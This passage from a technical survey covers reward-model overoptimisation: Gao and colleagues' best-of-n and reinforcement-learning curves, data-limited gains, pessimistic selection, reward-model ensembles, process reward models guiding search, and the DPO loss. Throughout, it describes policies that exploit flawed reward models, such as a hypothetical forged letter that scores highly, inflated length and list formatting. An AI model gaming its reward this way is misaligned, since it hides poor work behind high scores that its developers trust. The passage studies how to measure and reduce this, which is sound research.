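The proxy reward keeps rising as $n$ grows, but gold reward peaks at around $n = 80$. By $n = 1{,}000$, the developer would do slightly better by taking the first sample.

A developer who instead read 100 answers selected by best-of-1,000 would see about 63 forged letters, and the difficulty would be recognising them as forgeries.

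### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

In practice nobody knows the flaws in advance, so researchers measure how gold reward changes with $n$. Sampling a new batch for every $n$ would waste most of the computation. Instead, they draw one pool of $N$ responses per prompt, sort it by proxy reward, and average over all the subsets of size $n$ that they could have drawn. The response in position $i$ from the bottom wins in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets, so the estimate is

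$$\widehat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r^*\big(y_{(i)}\big),$$

where $y_{(i)}$ is the response in position $i$ and $r^*$ is the gold reward. The weights are the finite-sample version of $nF^{n-1}$. One pool gives the whole curve, though at $n = N$ the estimate relies on a single response per prompt.

Gao and colleagues used this estimator in their gold-model experiments. For the main comparison they kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, varied the size of the proxy, and shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average reward was zero. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves described the gold reward:

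$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning with PPO. Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most runs. The $\alpha$ term describes the gain and the $\beta$ term its erosion. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

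| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A figure caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

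With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, where the KL formula gives $n \approx 150$. The gain falls to zero at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Each extra nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, so pushing best-of-n far past its peak takes a very large number of samples. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, and Eisenstein and colleagues report much higher KL values for it than for best-of-n.

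Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They had no comparable test for the reinforcement-learning curve because they had already seen the data when they chose its form. That curve also has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small shifts. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

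Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$ coefficients under both methods, so the gains eroded more slowly. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and for reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ worked for all sizes. Gao and colleagues think $\beta$ mostly reflects failures on responses unlike the training data. In their example, longer answers win throughout the training data, and the reward model goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This explanation fits the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

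More preference data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, though without a clean formula for the coefficients. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The number of distinct comparisons mattered much more than the number of training steps. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655. (Guessing gives $\log 2$, or 0.693.)

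Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy therefore did not seem to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less. The study compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

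KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it, because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect reward. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. An explicit KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

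All these curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much messier. Gao and colleagues print the selected answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| $n$ | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
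| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the right answer to the riddle at $n = 10$ but picks nonsense at $n = 100$. The gold model, which is the standard of judgement, prefers the pothole to the sponge, so the standard is wrong in this case. We can't tell from one riddle how often that happens.

### How much selection can a dataset support?

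Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias look for the missing formula for data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how much gold reward a developer can gain with $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats. Their answer is that the gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

They derive it from a very simple model of preference data. There is a large universe of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A new prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. The annotators compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The base policy is blind to reward. The gain of any policy that uses the comparisons is then at most

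$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ would hold even for a perfect reward model. Raising the average of a normal variable by $\delta$ takes at least $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so $K$ nats can raise it by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. With a perfect reward model, best-of-1,000 uses 5.91 nats and gains 3.24 standard deviations, compared with a maximum of 3.44.

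The part with $M$ arises because the data cover only a limited number of responses. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible for the new prompt. The data give no reason to expect any other response to be better or worse than average, so the policy can at most pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $m$ normal variables is no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, which gives a limit of about the same form.

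The proof that a policy can get near the bound uses a dataset that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking. The resulting gain has $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ when the budgets are large. The same rate holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

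If this is right, extra data has sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about a quarter. The KL budget should grow like $\log M$, so for best-of-n the useful $n$ grows as a power of $M$. Drawing more samples than that brings no further guaranteed gain.

The model leaves out most of what a neural reward model learns. Because the gold rewards are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about a third that closely resembles one of them. Only $p$ represents generalisation across prompts. The proxy is also ideal. It equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so stronger optimisation never lowers the expected gold reward. The law therefore describes the best attainable gain and can't explain the decline after the peak.

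Aouad and his co-authors trained ten reward models in each setting, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the peak of each gold-reward curve. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

The results rule out growth as fast as $\sqrt M$. The case for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better by a statistically significant margin for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The fits to noisy labels explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, less than the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract. All the fits include a free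 constant, so they test the shape of the growth but not its predicted size.

Every prompt has 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also cover more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit attributed to $M$ could therefore come from seeing more kinds of prompt. The experiment did not train any policies. Besides best-of-n, it reweighted the same pools of responses exponentially by proxy reward, which imitates KL-regularised training and gave similar fits. Finding the peak also requires the gold model, so a developer without one can't choose $n$ this way.

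### Selection rules that don't sharpen with n

In best-of-n, the same number decides how many responses the system looks at and how strongly it selects among them. Huang and colleagues show what this costs. Let $\varepsilon^2$ again be the reward model's mean squared error on the initial policy's samples, and let $C$ be the average ratio of a good policy that one would like to match. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a sufficiently large $n$, the shortfall of best-of-n from that policy is at most of order

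$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and constants. The first term falls with $n$ because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good. The second rises because of the rare, badly overrated responses described earlier. The sum is smallest when $n$ is of order $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the shortfall is then of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$.

The best possible method has a shortfall of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is smaller than best-of-n's when the error is small. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best $n$ is around 460, and best-of-n has a shortfall of about 0.022, compared with about 0.003 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $n$ closes this gap in the worst case. Best-of-n achieves the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if coverage is measured by the good policy's largest ratio. When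 that ratio is close to the average one, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is nearly optimal.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws $n$ responses and gives each the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the weights average 1. It then draws responses one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. This approximates the policy that maximises proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, and $\beta$ limits how large it can get. A larger $n$ makes the approximation more accurate without making the selection any stronger.

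The forged letter scores 8 and the ordinary answers score 4. At $\beta = 1$, the average weight is 1 when $\lambda = 3.004$, so the letter gets a weight of about 5 and its share of the output rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the share is 0.9%. These shares stay the same however many samples the system draws. By contrast, best-of-1,000 returns the letter 63% of the time, and the exact solution with a KL penalty of 0.5 gives it a share of about 75%. The comparison with the KL solution is rough, because the same $\beta$ isn't equally strict under both penalties. The drawback is that an excellent answer with the same rarity and score as the letter would be just as rare in the output.

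Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on questions with known answers. On GSM8K, which consists of primary-school maths problems, they used the small language model Phi-3-Mini with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant. Best-of-8,192 had 5.6% lower accuracy than the initial policy, while InferenceTimePessimism had 0.9% higher accuracy. With ArmoRM, a much better reward model, both rules improved accuracy by 12% to 13%. Over all tasks and reward models, InferenceTimePessimism tended to do better than best-of-n, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best $\beta$ but kept $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n.

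They suspect that these tasks hide the advantage. When answers are simply right or wrong, the ideal policy samples only right answers, and the ratio of its probability to the initial policy's is the same for each of them. The largest and average ratios are then equal, and in that case best-of-n is already near-optimal. Tasks with finer grades of quality might show a clearer difference between the two rules.

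### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also try to correct the scores by training several reward models and combining their outputs. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose the gold reward has variance 1 and each model's error has a shared part with variance 0.5 and an individual part with variance 0.5, all normal and independent. With one model, half of the gain in proxy score is real. Averaging five models cuts the variance of the individual part to 0.1 and raises the real share to 62.5%. Even infinitely many models would only raise it to 67%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part.

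Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in an open-source version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained ensembles of five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. To combine the proxies' scores, they tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

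With 44-million-parameter proxies and $n$ up to 12,500, all three combinations ended with higher gold reward than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with flipped ones. The minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimisation over this range. The plain mean did overoptimise with flipped labels, since one member's very high score can outweigh the others. Under PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

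Random label flips may be an easy case for ensembles, because they don't push every member towards the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models pretrained from different seeds chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

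Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation. The two results are compatible, because models can be equally good on average and still be wrong about different responses. Two reward models with equal accuracy on a static test can therefore select different outputs.

Reward model ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n responses chosen by a single large reward model beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Pretraining several models is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper variants. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including one shared network with multiple output layers, small low-rank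 adapters on a common model, and averaging the models' parameters.

Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy with reinforcement learning against an ensemble of them, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble would probably reward the forged letter too if all its members had learned from the same labellers to favour long, well-documented answers.

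Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained policies both with a large reward model fitted to the same preference data as the ensemble and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2's scores revealed more reward hacking, which suggests that the large reward model shared some of the ensemble's mistakes.

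## What happens when a reward model guides search step by step?

Best-of-n selects once, after the policy has finished all its answers. On a multi-step problem, a system can instead score partial solutions, drop the weak ones, and use its remaining computation on the others. This works very well when the scores are accurate, but scoring errors do more damage than in best-of-n because the system selects many times and usually can't return to a partial solution it has dropped.

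### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. A step's score can estimate either how likely the step is to be correct or how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from there. These can differ because a policy may be unable to finish from a correct step or may reach the right answer despite a mistake. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term "value model" for a model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

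The training labels determine which of these a model learns. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people marked individual steps as right or wrong. Monte Carlo estimation is a cheaper method in which a language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues drew eight completions per step and got the best results by counting a step as correct if any of the eight reached that answer.

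A Monte Carlo label depends on the model that wrote the completions, so a process reward model can be accurate for one policy and wrong for another. Human labels don't remove the problem, because the steps still come from a particular policy. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that even best-of-n easily exploited a process reward model trained on PRM800K when the policy was PaLM 2. They suspect distribution shift, since GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K. Training a new process reward model for every policy would avoid the mismatch, but *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of compute.

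### Beam search and tree search

Beam search over reasoning steps works as follows:

1. The policy writes $K$ candidate first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best $b$.
3. The policy extends each survivor in $K/b$ different ways, which gives $K$ new candidates.
4. The system repeats the scoring and extension until the surviving solutions are complete.

With $b = 1$, this is greedy search. Some versions rank candidates by the score of the latest step, while others use a total over all steps.

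*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a softer rule called twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples partial solutions with probability proportional to their weight, so a low-scoring one may still be kept. Monte Carlo tree search is also softer, because it keeps the whole tree of partial solutions and can return to a branch it passed over earlier. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, adds a step, has the policy finish the solution from there, and passes the finished solution's score back up the branch.

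### How one early error removes every correct path

Suppose Ann has three times as many marbles as Ben, and together they have 48. How many does Ben have? The policy writes four first steps, with these made-up scores:

| First step | Score of the step | Finished answer | Score when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of 48 is 16, so Ben has 16 | 0.84 | 16 | 0.31 |
| Ben has 48 ÷ 3 = 16 | 0.81 | 16 | 0.27 |
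| There are four equal parts, and Ben has one | 0.79 | 12 | 0.93 |
| If Ben has $x$, then $x + 3x = 48$ | 0.76 | 12 | 0.90 |

A beam search with $b = 2$ keeps the two wrong steps, so every later candidate starts from Ben having 16 marbles. The next step gives Ann 48, which makes 64 in total, and the scores drop. But the search only compares the remaining candidates with each other, so it returns the highest-scoring wrong solution. If the third step had scored just 0.03 higher, the search would have kept a correct path. Best-of-4 finishes all four solutions, compares the last column, and returns 12.

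Search is attractive because it can also build on good steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, and any wrong step makes the solution fail. A single sample succeeds 11% of the time. If selection is perfect, best-of-8 succeeds 60% of the time, while greedy search with eight candidates per step almost never fails and generates about the same amount of text.

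Now suppose that, in both methods, each selection independently has a 10% chance of going wrong even when a correct candidate is available. Best-of-8 selects once, so its success rate falls from 60% to 54%. Greedy search selects ten times, so its success rate falls to $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

As in best-of-n, selection favours candidates that the reward model overrates, and in a step-by-step search the effect can build up. Once a flawed step has been overrated and kept, the reward model may overrate its continuations too, because they still contain that step. If the search adds up scores over steps, the excess score from the flawed step also stays in the total.

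Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on search from this effect. They assume that one of $n$ candidates is correct, that its quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and that every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best wrong score then exceeds the average wrong score by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. This excess overtakes $\Delta$ when the pool is larger than

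$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Under Dalal and colleagues' model, search beyond this size can still do better than taking a single sample, although they expect it to do worse. With $\Delta = \sigma$, the limit is about 2.6 candidates, but in a pool of 16 the correct candidate still gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random draw. As with best-of-n, independent normal noise alone doesn't make selection worse than chance.

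### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Static benchmarks for process reward models use stored solutions, mostly to maths problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) requires a model to find the first wrong step of a solution or conclude that every step is correct. The problems come from four sets, from GSM8K up to the competition problems of OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The main measure is F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by accepting everything. For example, one model trained by Zhang and colleagues recognised 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones, giving it an F1 of 7.7.

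Testing a process reward model on ProcessBench requires a cut-off to turn its scores into verdicts. As is usual, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses the cut-off with the highest F1 on the benchmark's GSM8K part and uses it for all four parts. Beam search needs no cut-off, only the right order among candidates for the same problem. A model whose scores run low on all hard problems could therefore do badly on ProcessBench and still guide a search well.

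PRMBench has finer labels. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it marks each step with error types grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Language models inserted the errors, and people checked them. These inserted errors may differ from the ones a policy makes on its own, and even more from the ones that survive repeated selection.

Neither benchmark reproduces the choice a search has to make between several continuations of one partial solution. *MPBench* (2025) gives this as a reason for a new benchmark, because existing ones don't adequately provide the grouped and tree-structured data needed to test search.

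### Step judgement, best-of-8 and greedy search

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared ProcessBench scores with best-of-8 results. They trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on four kinds of labels and used each to select among eight answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The accuracies are averages over seven maths and science test sets:

| Source of the step labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
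|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge, Qwen team's data | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model that was best at finding wrong steps came third in best-of-8, and none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, so the order could easily change with another sample.

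Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is a poor test of how well a reward model judges steps. Policies often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems, and best-of-n counts these solutions as successes. This benefits lenient process reward models and may lower the accuracy of strict ones, which mark such solutions down. Most of the public models were lenient. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the error 13.9% of the time, and only Zhang and colleagues' two final models exceeded 50%. Four public models were also largely judging outcomes, since they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

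Best-of-n accuracy can still measure how often users get the right answer, but it can't show whether a reward model would choose well between unfinished solutions.

The correlation between ProcessBench F1 and best-of-8 accuracy works out at 0.71 across the nine process reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues list. It falls to 0.32 without their own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has the highest score on both measures.

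They also ran greedy search, with eight candidates per step and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy:

| Method | ProcessBench F1 of the scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | – | 57.4% |
| Majority vote of 8 | – | 62.5% |
| Greedy search, Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 62.2% |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 63.5% |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 66.6% |
| Best-of-8, outcome model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 38.9 | 66.5% |

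The three process reward models rank in the same order on ProcessBench and in search, but the gaps between them differ in size. The Qwen 7B model led the Skywork model by 31 points on ProcessBench but by 1.3 points in search, where it did worse on two of the seven test sets. The large outcome model scored poorly on ProcessBench, yet selecting once with it worked as well as selecting step by step with the best process reward model.

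*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that its PathFinder-PRM-7B scored lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench (69.5 against 73.5) but higher on PRMBench (67.7 against 65.5) and in guided greedy search (48.3 against 46.8). One pair of models isn't enough to establish that PRMBench predicts search performance better than ProcessBench does.

### Search against independent samples

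In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested beam search with PaLM 2 on high-school competition problems. Beam search beat best-of-n at small computation budgets but lost its advantage as the budget grew, and on easy problems the larger budgets led to overoptimisation. They proposed choosing the method by the difficulty of the question, which at some budgets nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count that computation in the comparison.

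Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how the advantage disappears. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and guided the search with either a process reward model or a value model that predicts final success from a partial solution. The sample size is the number of complete solutions, which ranged from 1 to 32. At each step, the search generated eight candidates per surviving path. The measure is the share of problems with at least one correct complete solution.

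On GSM8K, search with the process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of independent sampling at a sample size of 1. It had fallen behind by a sample size of 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, independent sampling overtook search with the value model at a sample size of 4 and led by about 20 points at 32.

The comparison favours search, which generates about eight times as much text at the same sample size. But a system that must give one answer still has to find the correct solution among the 32, and the measure doesn't account for that difficulty. The study therefore shows that search loses correct solutions, but it doesn't show that best-of-32 would return better answers.

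To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed the partial solutions many times and checked which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the value model, the cause was selection, meaning that the search had at least one workable partial solution but dropped them all. In the rest, the policy had produced no workable partial solution at some step.

Distribution shift made this worse. On the hardest MATH problems, search with the value model trailed by 23.9 points at a sample size of 32. When Yu and colleagues left these problems out of the value model's training data, the gap grew to 32.8 points. The policy's training data also lacked them, so the value model may not be the only cause.

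They tried choosing survivors at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance. On MATH this raised the chance of keeping a workable solution by up to 6.1 points, at the highest temperature they tested. Since the scores estimate probabilities, the choice at that temperature is almost uniform. Eight nearly random candidates out of 64 therefore included a workable one more often than the top eight did, probably because the top eight resemble one another and share the same mistakes.

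Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, made the relevant comparison for a single answer. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 problem sets with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest 7-billion-parameter model in Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench comparison.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
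| Best-of-8, score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, $b = 4$, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Any of 8 samples correct | 79.8% | 82 |

No search method beat best-of-8, and most used far more compute. Both greedy searches were significantly worse than best-of-8, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not. More than tripling the number of candidates per step didn't help greedy search. The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one set of science questions, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, though tree search would still need about eleven times as many tokens. This implementation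 of tree search uses the process reward model only on finished solutions, so its relative success isn't evidence for scoring partial ones.

Cinquin and colleagues found that scores near the end of a solution correlated at about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer, and scores ten steps earlier at about 0.37. They see this as a sign that the model estimates the value of early steps poorly. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect score can't fully predict how an unfinished solution will turn out. Either way, beam search makes its first eliminations with the least informative scores. The correlation was also lower on problem sets other than GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the model's training problems.

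### When guided search holds up

Several 2026 studies report gains from guided search, but usually over a weaker baseline than best-of-n. Dalal and colleagues tested beam search guided by a Math-Shepherd process reward model on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With $b = 4$ and 16 candidates per step, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral 7B, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. The baseline was a single sample, so best-of-n might have gained as much. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search brings Qwen2.5-3B to about the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version on three maths sets, but this comparison also omits best-of-n.

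Dalal and colleagues also replaced the process reward model with perplexity, which measures how well the policy predicts its own text. Search then did not improve accuracy for any of the three policies. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.4 points at $b = 4$, but that is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that search did harm. There is much stronger evidence that the two scorers differ.

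Step-by-step guidance did worse than selection among finished answers where researchers compared the two at equal budgets. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right. On GSM8K, picking the best of four finished answers with an outcome reward model gave 66.8%, while guidance by a process reward model gave 59.2%. The gap grew to 9.95 points at a budget of 8 and 12.69 points at 32, because guidance improved more slowly as the budget increased. These results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

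Better scorers let a search use more candidates. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the policy is Qwen3-1.7B, and the beam search keeps four partial solutions and expands each into 4, 8 or 12 candidates. A process reward model trained jointly on step labels and final outcomes had its clearest advantage with the larger numbers of candidates. With 12, it led a value model trained only on outcomes by 4.9%. A model trained on pseudo-labels for the steps did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of candidates.

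Other methods keep the process reward model but rely on it less. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) treats each score as uncertain and keeps partial solutions that would still be competitive if the scores were somewhat wrong. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) removes steps that fail a symbolic check before its process reward model ranks the rest. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a budget of eight, the check raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 51.5%. A symbolic check doesn't share the learned model's mistakes, but it works only where software can verify a step.

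A search can also finish each candidate before judging it. *GPRM* (2026) scores a step using everything that follows it, so in step-by-step search the policy must first complete every candidate solution. Yu and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which the value model scored one completion of each partial solution instead of the partial solution itself. The search then kept a workable candidate 1.7 to 6.0 points more often, depending on the problem set. However, the policy has to write a full solution for every candidate at every step, which removes much of the computational saving that made judging partial solutions attractive.

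## How does DPO move a policy away from its preference data?

DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, but it often makes even the preferred responses less likely. The loss compares the two responses in a pair only with each other, and it does not specify which other responses should gain any probability they lose.

### From the KL-regularised optimum to the DPO loss

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

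$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the $Z(x)$ term is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

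Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, which is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

The gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. This weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap between the implicit rewards widens, but it never reaches zero. If the data always labels the same response in a pair as preferred, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in probabilities is enough to reach a given loss, but $\beta$ sets no limit on the change.

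### What the loss leaves free

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 nats and that of the rejected response by 30. The implicit rewards are then $-1$ and $-3$. The loss on this pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Yet the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely, and the probability lost by both responses has gone to responses that no one labelled. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had gained 10 nats and the rejected one had lost 10.

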